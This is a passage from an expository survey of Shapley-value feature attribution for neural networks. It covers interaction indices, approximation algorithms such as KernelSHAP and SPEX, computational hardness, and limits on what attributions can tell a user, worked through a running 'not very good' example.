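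However, this measure can penalize correct behavior. If 60% of scans are healthy, the best prediction from an almost completely black scan is "healthy" with a probability of about 0.6. The most likely class is then always "healthy", which counts as a bias of 0.74 bits even though the network has made no mistake. The other results are better evidence for MCal. It improved accuracy at every level of masking. On the brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved the original prediction better on their own with MCal. That last test relies on masking too, which is a problem for many benchmarks of attribution methods.

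## Whether one number per feature is enough

Under any removal rule, a network with d features has 2^d payoffs, and an attribution reduces them to d scores. This hides how features work together, which is why an exclusive-or and a pair of copies got identical Shapley values in bits. In the review "not very good", the word "good" has a Shapley value of 1.67, which averages its strong positive effect alone and its negative effect next to "not". *TT-FSI* (2026) argues more broadly that such joint effects often matter most to a decision in tree ensembles and neural networks, and that ordinary SHAP scores don't reveal them.

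One remedy is to score groups of features as well as single ones, but groups overlap, so an analyst needs a rule for dividing credit among them. Most inputs also have far too many groups to list.

### Harsanyi dividends

In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi described a way to split a payoff among groups without counting anything twice. The dividend of a group S is the part of its payoff that its smaller subgroups don't account for:

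m(S) = v(S) − Σ m(T), summed over all smaller groups T inside S

Here the empty coalition has a payoff of zero. "Not" alone scores −1 and "good" alone scores 4, so "not good" would score 3 if the words had no joint effect. It scores −3, so the pair has a dividend of −6. "Very" scores 0 alone but adds 2 to "good". The dividends of the single words and pairs add up to −1, but the full review scores −2, so the three words together have a dividend of −1.

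These dividends are the weights on the unanimity games in the proof of Shapley's theorem, so the dividends of all the groups inside a coalition add up to its payoff. Harsanyi also proved that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the group's members:

| Group | Dividend | Share of "not" | Share of "very" | Share of "good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | −1 | −1 | | |
| good | 4 | | | 4 |
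| not, good | −6 | −3 | | −3 |
| very, good | 2 | | 1 | 1 |
| not, very, good | −1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Sum | −2 | −4.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

The last column explains the puzzling 1.67. "Good" contributes 4 by itself and loses most of that to its half of the conflict with "not". (Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, used the same result to design a network that computes its own Shapley values.)

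Dividends lose no information, but they don't condense it, because d features have 2^d − 1 of them. Most interaction scores therefore cover only groups up to a maximum size, often two, and need a rule for handling the dividends of larger groups.

### Three ways to score pairs

For a pair of features, the basic quantity is the change in one feature's marginal contribution when the other is present:

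Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

For "not" and "good", this is −6 without "very" and −7 with it. The best-known indices combine these two numbers in different ways.

The Shapley interaction index, for which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens supplied axioms in 1999, treats the pair as a single player in a random order. "Very" comes before that player in half the orders, so the score is −6.5. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes an index that keeps the two words separate and counts "very" as present only if it comes before both. That happens in a third of the orders, so the score is −6.33. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) fits a model with scores for single words and pairs to all the payoffs at once. It uses the weights that would produce Shapley values if the model had scores for single words only.

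| Index | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction | −4.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | −0.5 | −6.5 | 1.5 | −7.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | 0 | 4 | −0.33 | −6.33 | 1.67 | −2 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.83 | 0.17 | 4.17 | −0.5 | −6.5 | 1.5 | −2 |

All three satisfy versions of linearity, symmetry and the null-feature axiom for groups. With completeness added, these axioms single out the Shapley value, but they no longer determine a unique rule once pairs get scores too. Take a game that pays 1 only when three features are all present. Symmetry gives every feature the same score a and every pair the same score b, and completeness requires 3a + 3b = 1. Nothing determines a and b separately, so each index needs a further condition:

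- The Shapley interaction index requires a pair's score to equal one feature's Shapley value with the other always present, minus its value with the other always absent. For "not" and "good", that is −7.5 − (−1) = −6.5. The index gives up completeness, because the single-word scores already add up to −2 before the pairs contribute another −5.5.
- The Shapley-Taylor index keeps completeness and forbids credit for large groups from reaching scores below the maximum size. This makes a = 0 and b = 1/3. The single-word scores are simply the dividends.
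- Faith-Shap keeps completeness and requires the best fit to the payoffs, which makes a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found that giving up completeness can exaggerate interactions or give them what seems to be the wrong sign. Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley-Taylor index assigns too much credit to the largest groups it allows. In the three-feature game, however, their own index gives every feature a negative score, although no feature ever lowers the payoff. An analyst who wants pair scores therefore has to choose among conditions that are all harder to defend than Shapley's original four.

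*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) raises the further problem that a negative interaction can mean opposite things. If either of a dog's ears is enough for a payoff of 1, the pair has a dividend of −1 because the ears substitute for each other. If "good" alone gives a payoff of 1 and adding "not" reduces it to 0, that pair also has a dividend of −1, but because one word cancels the other. The single-feature dividends distinguish these two examples, since both ears have a dividend of 1, while "good" has 1 and "not" has 0. A user who sees only a list of the strongest interactions can't tell the cases apart.

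### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Gradients has a similar extension. Its score for feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can apply the method again and find out how much feature j contributed to that score. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, call the result Integrated Hessians, after the matrix of second derivatives. For two different features and a baseline of zero, it is

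Γᵢⱼ(x) = xᵢxⱼ ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (αβx) dα dβ

The second derivative measures how much one feature's effect depends on the other feature, much as Δᵢⱼ does for coalitions. Sarpong and Commey describe the method as the continuous counterpart of the Shapley-Taylor index. All the entries, including those that pair a feature with itself, add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The two methods can still disagree about a simple interaction. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), neither feature has any effect alone, so the pair's dividend is the whole output of 1. Integrated Gradients attributes x₁x₂/2 to each feature, and applying it again splits each half equally. This assigns 1/2 in total to the interaction and 1/4 to each feature as its own effect. A feature can therefore have a positive entry with itself even if it has no effect alone.

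Janizek and colleagues designed the method for any network architecture, but it relies on second derivatives. A network built only from weighted sums and ReLU units is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The analyst first has to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus, ln(1 + e^z), which slightly changes the network.

### The trade-off between efficiency and consistency

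Suppose an AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a diabetic patient and attributes 1 unit to test result A, 1 to B and 2 to C. The doctor asks what it would recommend without C and expects an answer near 2. The system recommends 3, and now attributes 1.5 units each to A and B. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*. Both explanations satisfy completeness, which the paper calls efficiency, but they contradict each other.

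They define an explanation method as consistent if it gives the same simple function for every masked version of an input, and efficient if that function matches the network on the version being explained. They prove that, for some networks, no method can be both if explanations have to be simpler than the networks they explain. This is because a single function that matches the network on every masked version is equivalent to the network on those inputs, so it isn't simpler.

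This "impossible trinity" nearly restates the definitions, and it doesn't specify how large the error has to be. A second theorem gives a lower bound for the case where an analyst uses several simple explanations, each for its own set of coalitions. The total error of these explanations plus their total disagreement with their average is at least the error of that average. Allowing some inconsistency can therefore lower the error, but only up to a limit.

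Higher-order terms reduce the conflict by making the explanation less simple. In the three-word game, adding a term for each pair lowers the typical error of the best additive model from 1.7 to 0.125. But the larger model uses seven numbers to describe eight, so it simplifies very little. Such models can simplify more when inputs have more features. Zhang and colleagues used penalized regression, which drops weak terms, to fit products of features to movie reviews and photographs. In the most favorable comparison, their error was 31.8 times lower than that of another method. Their algorithms minimize an error closely related to the one measured, whereas SHAP is constrained to match the model's output on the full input exactly.

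### Whether networks use only a few interactions

A 231-word movie review has 26,565 pairs of words and about 2 million triples. Nobody could read that many scores, so interactions are useful as explanations only if nearly all of them are close to zero. A group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that they are, and that a trained network's reasoning on an input therefore amounts to a short list of symbolic patterns. The group's test of masks in the previous section relies on the same idea.

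Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, derived an upper bound on the number of strong dividends under three conditions:

- Groups above some maximum size have no dividends.
- On average, the network's output for the correct class rises as more features become visible.
- The output doesn't collapse when features are hidden. If a fraction q of the features is visible, the average output is at least q^p of its full value, for some constant p. With p = 1.5, for example, half the features must preserve at least 35% of the output.

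Under these conditions, the dividends of all groups of a given size add up to a fairly small total, so only a few can be strong unless large positive and negative dividends cancel each other. The theorem doesn't rule out such cancellation, and more cancellation makes the bound weaker.

Ren and colleagues then measured dividends in three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. About 30 to 50 of the 1,024 possible groups had dividends above 5% of the strongest dividend. The theoretical bound was much looser, at about 180 to 290 groups.

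They also list cases in which the claim fails. If a network must decide whether a sequence has an odd number of ones, every group matters. A more common problem is redundancy. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for a network to recognize the sky, all 1,023 non-empty groups of patches have dividends of +1 or −1, so a simple rule looks as complicated as a function can be.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, deal with this by adding OR interactions, which count if at least one member of the group is present. The sky then needs a single term. They also replace the conditions on group size and on collapse with one that requires the average output to change smoothly as features appear. In image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a classifier of 3D shapes, the average number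 of strong interactions ranged from 10 to 79. The 100 strongest terms reproduced the outputs for all masked versions almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. (R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that an explanation accounts for.)

The fit is partly due to the method, which searches for the scores with the smallest total size that match every output within a small tolerance. But 100 terms could not fit about 1,000 unrelated numbers this well, so the networks must behave quite regularly under masking. It is less clear whether this regularity extends to complete inputs, because the researchers used only 9 to 13 features at a time. For images, they usually chose the ten most active of 25 blocks and left the other 15 visible, and for text they picked meaningful phrases by hand.

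Some interactions also recur across inputs. A list of 100 covered 83% of the strong interactions in photographs of people with glasses and 69% of those in 3D models of motorbikes, though each object had only nine labeled parts, which limited the number of possible groups. Two networks trained on separate halves of a dataset shared more than 70% of the effects of single features and 33% of the effects of groups of six. Interactions among more features therefore seem more likely to reflect accidents of training.

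This evidence doesn't establish the strongest conclusion, that networks reason in symbolic patterns. Zhang and colleagues concede that AND and OR interactions are only one possible representation and aren't fully equivalent to the function the network computes. A short list of terms can summarize a network's behavior without corresponding to steps in its computation.

### Searching long inputs with SPEX

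*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), short for Spectral Explainer, treats sparsity as a practical assumption. In its example sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress," single-feature methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, which is strange for two negative words. SPEX finds that the double negative produces the positive effect.

Methods that list every possible group can handle about 20 features, but SPEX can handle about 1,000. It doesn't search for Harsanyi dividends directly because they amplify noise. The dividend of a group of ten adds and subtracts 1,024 payoffs, so independent random errors in the payoffs grow by a factor of 32. SPEX uses Fourier coefficients instead:

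F(T) = (1/2^d) Σ_S (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S)

Each coefficient averages the values of all coalitions S, with a plus sign if S contains an even number of T's features and a minus sign if it contains an odd number. The coefficient for "not" and "good" is −1.625, and multiplying it by 4 gives −6.5, the pair's interaction index under Banzhaf weights. Analysts can convert the complete set of coefficients into any of the scores described above.

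The search borrows from the error-correcting codes that protect messages on noisy channels:

1. SPEX chooses masks in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into 256 buckets and reveals only the sum in each bucket. If few coefficients are large, most buckets contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats the measurement with certain features switched from visible to hidden or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched features, so each repetition gives one clue about the group's members.
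3. A standard decoding algorithm identifies the group from these clues. The code makes this possible for groups of up to five features with about 5 log₂ d repetitions, or 50 for 1,000 features.
4. SPEX uses three different sortings and subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other buckets that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its bucket, and the process repeats.

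For 100 features, SPEX takes about 20,000 runs of the network, although there are more than 75 million possible groups of five features. On movie reviews and two sets of reading-comprehension questions, it predicted the network's outputs for randomly masked texts up to about 20% better than single-feature methods did. Random masks hide about half of the text, so this result, like the Banzhaf value, mainly describes how the network handles text with many gaps.

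Two other tests are closer to what a user would want. HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than Faith-Shap did with groups of up to three sentences. In one 128-sentence text, SPEX's strongest group of three was exactly the three sentences people had marked. This agreement is good evidence only if the model uses the same sentences as people.

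The other test was a puzzle in which a runaway trolley heads away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle. This diagnosis is more useful than SHAP's, but it comes from a single prompt.

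### ProxySPEX and the remaining limits

Twenty thousand runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity. If a group has a large coefficient, the groups formed by leaving out one member usually have large coefficients too. This was true of more than 80% of such subgroups in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

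Boosted decision trees are good at learning functions of this kind because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX masks the input at random, trains the trees to predict the language model's output from the mask, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough. On texts of up to 512 words, its explanations were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than the best single-feature model. It reduced running time by a factor of about three for a small sentiment model and about five for the image model CLIP, which was less than the reduction in the number of runs.

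The method also works on parts of a network. Butler and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, treating the attention heads, which pass information between tokens, as features and the model's accuracy on history questions as the payoff. The model kept more of its accuracy when they used interactions to decide which heads to remove than when they used single scores. Interactions within a layer were stronger in the later layers.

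But if the trees fit poorly, ProxySPEX explains the trees rather than the language model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors and adding them to the result. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction gets noisier as groups get larger, though, and they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For longer inputs, they usually use the trees alone, with a faster and more exact way of extracting the interactions.

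A faithful list of interactions can still be hard to use. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores and call for better visualizations. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes SPEX and ProxySPEX as more faithful but finds that researchers struggle to interpret complex combinations of words and phrases.

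## Whether Shapley values can be computed for large networks

Every payoff has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula, so an analyst who can only run the network and read its output needs all 2^d payoffs to get exact scores for d features. For 20 features that is about a million payoffs, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. At a thousand payoffs per second, 20 features take 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. Marginal and conditional averaging take even longer, because each payoff is then an average over many runs. Integrated Gradients usually needs only 20 to 300 gradients, regardless of the number of features.

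Exact scores are therefore available only for small inputs and for models with a convenient structure. For everything else, analysts have to estimate.

### Models with fast exact algorithms

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. It is at least as hard because SHAP values add up to f(x) minus the average output (completeness), so anyone who has them can find the average by subtraction.

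The other direction takes more work. To score feature i when all features are yes-or-no, let each of the n other features join a coalition with probability q and otherwise take a random value. The average output is then

Σₖ qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ Vₖ

where Vₖ is the sum of the payoffs of all coalitions of size k. This is an ordinary average output, except that each feature takes its actual value more often than in the data. Computing it for n + 1 values of q gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine every Vₖ. The analyst does this twice, with feature i fixed first at its actual value and then at the alternative. The Shapley weights depend only on the size of a coalition, so these sums are enough to calculate the score.

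Average outputs are easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. Computing them for logistic regression and for networks with sigmoid units is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The scale of the output matters, as it did for "not bad". Shapley values for logistic regression are hard to compute when the output is a probability but trivial when it is log-odds, because the model is linear in log-odds.

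The removal rule matters too. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) mapped out the cases in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. "Hard" in the table means NP-hard or a similar level of difficulty:

| Model | Fixed baseline or marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that add up predictions | Fast | Fast for independent features, otherwise generally hard |
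| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is hard even with a fixed baseline, the simplest removal rule. These results describe the worst case, so a particular network may still be manageable. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. They found that exact computation takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is bounded, but that limiting the depth instead doesn't help. This is discouraging for large networks, which are usually wide as well as deep. *Verified SHAP* (2026) is about finding provable bounds on a network's exact scores.

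### Sampling the joining orders

The most direct way to estimate Shapley values is to apply their definition to T random orders of the features, adding the features one at a time in each order and averaging each feature's marginal contributions. Papillon and Miolane (2026) note in *TopoSHAP* that this takes about T × d runs of the network for d features, and that the estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average. The estimates also satisfy completeness, because the contributions in each order do.

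The typical error is the standard deviation of a feature's marginal contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the review "not very good", the contributions of "not" have a standard deviation of 3.35. Sampling 100 orders would therefore estimate its score of −4.33 with a typical error of 0.33, and reducing the error to 0.03 would take about 10,000 orders. The number of features doesn't appear in this formula, but more features require more runs of the network. Sampling 100 orders of 1,000 features takes 100,000 runs.

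In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) needed reference values to test their own method, so they sampled until the scores settled. Their networks were tiny by current standards, but this still took about 800,000 iterations per sequence for DNA sequences of 200 letters. For 50 images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, they report 6 million evaluations and about four hours.

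### KernelSHAP and its regression

Sampling orders makes poor use of each run, because a payoff contributes only to the scores of the features that join just before and just after it. KernelSHAP uses every payoff to estimate all the scores at once. It fits the additive model g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, where the sum covers the members of S, by minimizing

Σ_S π(S) [v(S) − g(S)]²

with the weights, or kernel,

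π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and full coalitions the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the model to match both exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients of the best fit are the Shapley values. An equivalent result had appeared in econometrics in 1988.

With three features, the six other coalitions each have a weight of 1/3. Fitting the payoffs of "not very good", with the scores constrained to add up to −2, gives −4.33, 0.67 and 1.67, as before. With ten features, each single-feature coalition has a weight of 0.1 and each five-feature coalition only 0.0014.

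Changing the kernel's weights changes the quantity being computed as well as the algorithm. With equal weights for all coalitions and no constraint, the regression gives the Banzhaf values. If only the full input and the inputs with one feature missing have nonzero weight, there are d + 1 payoffs and d + 1 coefficients, so the regression fits perfectly, and each feature's score is the drop in output from removing it.

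The full regression still needs all 2^d payoffs, so KernelSHAP fits a random sample of coalitions. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it reached the same accuracy as sampling orders with fewer model runs. But on the digit network, Ancona and colleagues found it less accurate than simple sampling. They suspect its additive model is poorly suited to complex networks.

### Better samples and richer models

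KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel, which favors very small and very large ones. With 100 features, about a fifth of the coalitions it draws have just one feature present or just one missing. Musco and Witter (2024) replaced this rule of thumb in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. A leverage score measures how much a regression depends on one data point, which here is a coalition. They proved that the leverage score of a coalition S is 1/C(d, |S|), where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size among d features. The scores therefore add up to the same total for every size, so their method, Leverage SHAP, can pick a size with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, about 2% of the coalitions it draws have just one feature present or just one missing.

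Musco and Witter proved that, for a model with d inputs, Leverage SHAP needs a number of runs roughly proportional to d log d to fit almost as well as the full regression, with high probability. Their bound on the errors in the scores is looser when an additive model fits the payoffs badly, so the guarantee is weakest for networks with strong interactions. The bound can't guarantee a fixed percentage error, because estimating Shapley values that accurately is NP-hard. On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the standard software. Musco and Witter tested it on tree models, whose exact scores can be computed quickly, so the test doesn't show how large the gain would be for neural networks.

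Both programs also use paired sampling, which evaluates every sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In Musco and Witter's tests across sample sizes, this alone cut the error to about a quarter or less. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the payoffs of complementary coalitions. If the example network scored both "not" and "very good" ten points higher, every Shapley value would stay the same. Paired sampling separates these differences from the irrelevant sums, so the regression doesn't have to fit the sums. But a sample of m runs contains only m/2 independent observations, so an improvement isn't guaranteed.

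*PolySHAP* (2026) makes the regression more flexible by adding terms for groups of features. The estimate then divides each group's term equally among its members, like a Harsanyi dividend. With paired sampling, adding pairs of features doesn't change the estimate, because they affect only the sums. Adding triples does improve it, but 100 features form 161,700 triples. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP uses boosted trees, as ProxySPEX does, to find the most important groups with an odd number of members, and includes only those.

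With about 100 runs per feature, the squared errors compare as follows, with sampled orders set to 100:

| Method | Sentiment network, 14 tokens | Vision transformer, 16 patches | Tree model of crime rates, 101 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled orders | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leverage SHAP | 12 | 29 | 28 |
| RegressionMSR (boosted trees with a correction for their errors) | 5 | 8 | 21 |
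| OddSHAP | 7 | 11 | 5 |

The newer methods are clearly better than sampling orders, but OddSHAP beats RegressionMSR only on larger inputs, where all the test models are trees. Fumagalli and colleagues needed exact scores to measure the errors, and they could calculate these for the two neural networks because the networks have so few features. This leaves neural networks with hundreds of features untested.

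Results on trees may not carry over to deep networks. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. It was the most accurate method on one tree model and close to the best on another. But its error was about 2.6 times that of sampled orders on the sentiment network and about 4.4 times on the vision transformer. They conclude that interactions among many features are negligible in trees but not in deep networks.

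### Using the layers of the network

The methods described so far treat the network as a black box. DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed alongside KernelSHAP, uses the fact that a network is a chain of simple parts. The exact Shapley values of one weighted sum, one ReLU or one max-pooling unit are easy to calculate. DeepSHAP divides each of these values by the change in the corresponding input, which gives a multiplier similar to a derivative. It then combines the multipliers layer by layer, as in the chain rule.

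Shapley values don't obey the chain rule. For example, when f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the inner sum rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and the output rises by 2. DeepSHAP therefore multiplies the contributions of 2 and 1 by 2/3 and gets 1.33 and 0.67. The true Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because x₁ alone produces an output of 1 and x₂ alone produces an output of 0. Ancona and colleagues note that with a fixed baseline of zero, DeepSHAP is the same as the standard version of DeepLIFT. Its results therefore also depend on how the network implements a function.

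Their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), passes whole distributions through the layers. For each feature and each coalition size, it needs the average output over random coalitions of that size, with and without the feature. DASP finds these averages without drawing any coalitions:

1. It treats the input to each first-layer neuron as normally distributed, since it is a sum of many randomly included terms, and calculates the mean and variance.
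2. It uses known formulas to find the mean and variance after each later operation. For example, if the input to a ReLU has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 0.40. A method that tracked only the mean would get 0.
3. At the output, it subtracts the mean without the feature from the mean with it, and averages the differences over coalition sizes.

Using every size takes about d² passes, or 615,000 for a digit image, and each pass takes twice as much computation as an ordinary one. Ancona and colleagues found that a few evenly spaced sizes were enough. On a medical dataset with 18 features, and on the DNA and digit networks, DASP came closer to the Shapley values than DeepLIFT, occlusion or Integrated Gradients. Sampling needed many more runs to match DASP. But sampling eventually reaches the right answer and DASP may not, because it treats neurons in the same layer as independent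 and their values as normally distributed.

L-Shapley and C-Shapley, which the group behind L2X published in 2019, rely on the structure of the input instead. In a text or an image, a feature may interact mainly with its neighbors. L-Shapley therefore calculates each word's Shapley value within a small window around it, with all words outside the window absent. If the window includes two words on either side, each word has 16 marginal contributions, however long the text is. C-Shapley considers only unbroken runs of words, which reduces the number to 9.

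L-Shapley's score for a word is exact if none of the word's interactions reach outside its window, since the Shapley value is built from the dividends of the groups that contain the word. But in "not a film that anyone could call good", "good" is seven words away from the "not" that reverses it, so a five-word window would leave "good" with its full positive score.

### Networks with exact scores built in

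HarsanyiNet avoids estimation by restricting the network. Each hidden unit is active only if every input in a particular set is present, and the output is a weighted sum of all the units. A unit's contribution to the output is therefore part of the Harsanyi dividend of its set. Dividing each unit's contribution equally among the inputs in its set, then adding up each input's shares, gives the exact Shapley values in the same forward pass as the prediction.

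Chen and colleagues checked this against full calculations with up to 12 features and found errors of around one ten-millionth, due only to rounding. The restriction lowered accuracy only slightly on simple tasks. HarsanyiNet correctly classified 99.2% of handwritten digits and 89.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. ShapNet, an earlier design with built-in Shapley values, reached only 20.5% on CIFAR-10 in its shallow version, which computes the values exactly, and 73.5% in its deep version, which doesn't.

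HarsanyiNet can't explain an existing network trained in the ordinary way. The baseline is also part of the network's design, so scores relative to a different baseline require a different network. For photographs, the features are positions in the output of an initial convolutional layer, so each score applies to a small region of the image rather than a single pixel.

### Learning to predict the scores

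If an analyst has thousands of predictions to explain, a second network can learn to produce the scores. FastSHAP, which the group behind REAL-X published in 2021, trains an explainer network φ by minimizing

E[(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x))²]

over random training inputs x and random coalitions S, where the sum covers the members of S. It draws the coalitions with KernelSHAP's probabilities and corrects the scores so that they satisfy completeness. This is KernelSHAP's regression for all inputs at once. The Shapley values are the best solution for each input, so training never requires examples of correct scores. The payoffs can come from a surrogate model trained on partial inputs. After training, each explanation takes one pass through the explainer.

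A later version for vision transformers scores 196 image patches. It hides patches by blocking the transformer's attention to them, which avoids the black squares that distort other networks' predictions.

A learned explainer can make errors that go unnoticed because its scores always look plausible and add up correctly. Chen and colleagues measured such errors on three HarsanyiNets for tabular data with 8 to 12 features, where exact scores were available. FastSHAP's typical errors were 0.27, 0.47 and 0.53, compared with 0.70, 1.31 and 0.76 for DeepSHAP. However, Chen and colleagues developed a competing method, and their comparison uses its unusual architecture. An analyst can check an explainer more directly by comparing its scores with those from a sampling method on a few dozen inputs.

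### Choosing the players

The easiest way to reduce the number of payoffs is to use fewer players. An analyst can score words instead of word fragments, sentences instead of words, or frames instead of pixels. SPEX's tests on reading comprehension, for instance, used sentences. However, grouping also changes the scores.

Suppose a model answers a question about a video of 100 frames, and one word of the question is essential. The payoff is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The word's Shapley value depends on whether the frames are separate players:

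| The model needs the word and | Word's score with 100 frames as players | Word's score with the video as one player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one frame | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| All 100 frames | 0.01 | 0.5 |

If any single frame is enough, almost every order adds a frame before the word, so the word nearly always completes the answer. If every frame is necessary, the word and the 100 frames all get equal scores. The word's score is correct for each game, but the two scores give opposite impressions of how much the model relies on the video.

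Pollard and Wray (2025) faced this choice in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, when they studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated whole frames and single words as the players, and the model's raw score for the correct answer as the payoff. To remove a player, they blacked out the frame or replaced the word with spaces. Even with this grouping and a sampling method, the calculation was so slow that they used only 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets.

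They summarized the results in two ways, both based on the sizes of the scores regardless of sign. For FrozenBiLM, an early model that sees ten frames, the shares on one dataset were:

| | Video | Question | Answer options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the total | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Share after averaging per frame or word | 31% | 46% | 23% |

The answer options rank first by one measure and last by the other because they contain many words. In five of the six models, the video contributed less than its share of the total. The exception was VideoLLaMA3, which processes up to 180 frames and relied heavily on video, especially for hour-long recordings. Individual frames consistently contributed less than individual words. Adding more answer options raised the video's contribution.

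Pollard and Wray conclude that the models underuse video. They may be right, but neighboring frames often show nearly the same thing, and the table of invented scores shows that interchangeable frames get little credit even when the model can't answer without the video. Repeating the analysis with the whole video as one player would help separate the two explanations. If the only other players were the question and the answer options, the analysis would need just eight payoffs per question.

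Players can also overlap. TopoSHAP explains networks that process molecules as atoms, bonds and rings, and it treats each atom, bond and ring as a player in the same game. Removing an atom leaves its ring in place, and the ring's features are usually computed from those of its atoms, so they can still contain information about the removed atom. Papillon and Miolane found signs of this in the scores and designed new ring features. With these, the explanations recovered the relevant structures as well as before or better.

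They also applied Shapley values to the network itself, with 11 types of connection between structures as the players and accuracy as the payoff. With only 2,048 possible coalitions, they could calculate the scores exactly. To decide which connections to keep, they removed connections one at a time, compared the most promising designs after full training, and chose the one that performed best on validation data. They didn't rely on the Shapley scores for this decision because two connections that do the same job can share the credit.

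## What a user may conclude from an attribution

Even exact scores help only if they answer the user's question. A refused loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would change the decision, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects its network's prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing at questions like these. Other critics have constructed classifiers in which the largest Shapley value goes to a feature that isn't needed for the prediction.

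### One score for opposite slopes

Two functions of a single input are enough to show the problem:

f(x) = x² − x and g(x) = x − x²

The functions f(x) = x² − x and g(x) = x − x² both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and at the input x = 1, so any complete method gives x a score of 0 in both. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f by 0.11 and lowers g by 0.11. A user who sees only the score can't tell which way the output will move when x changes, and may wrongly infer that it won't move at all.

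Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival. However, a value near zero can also result when a rule has opposite effects in different contexts.

### Framing the question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a user knows the input and the baseline, and wants to decide between two kinds of model. In models of the first kind, F₀, the output rises with feature j near the input. In the second kind, F₁, it falls. The user sees only the attribution φ and applies some decision rule h, where h(φ) is the probability of answering "falls". (The rule may involve a coin toss.) Its quality has two parts:

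Specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) over all models in F₀

Sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ) over all models in F₁

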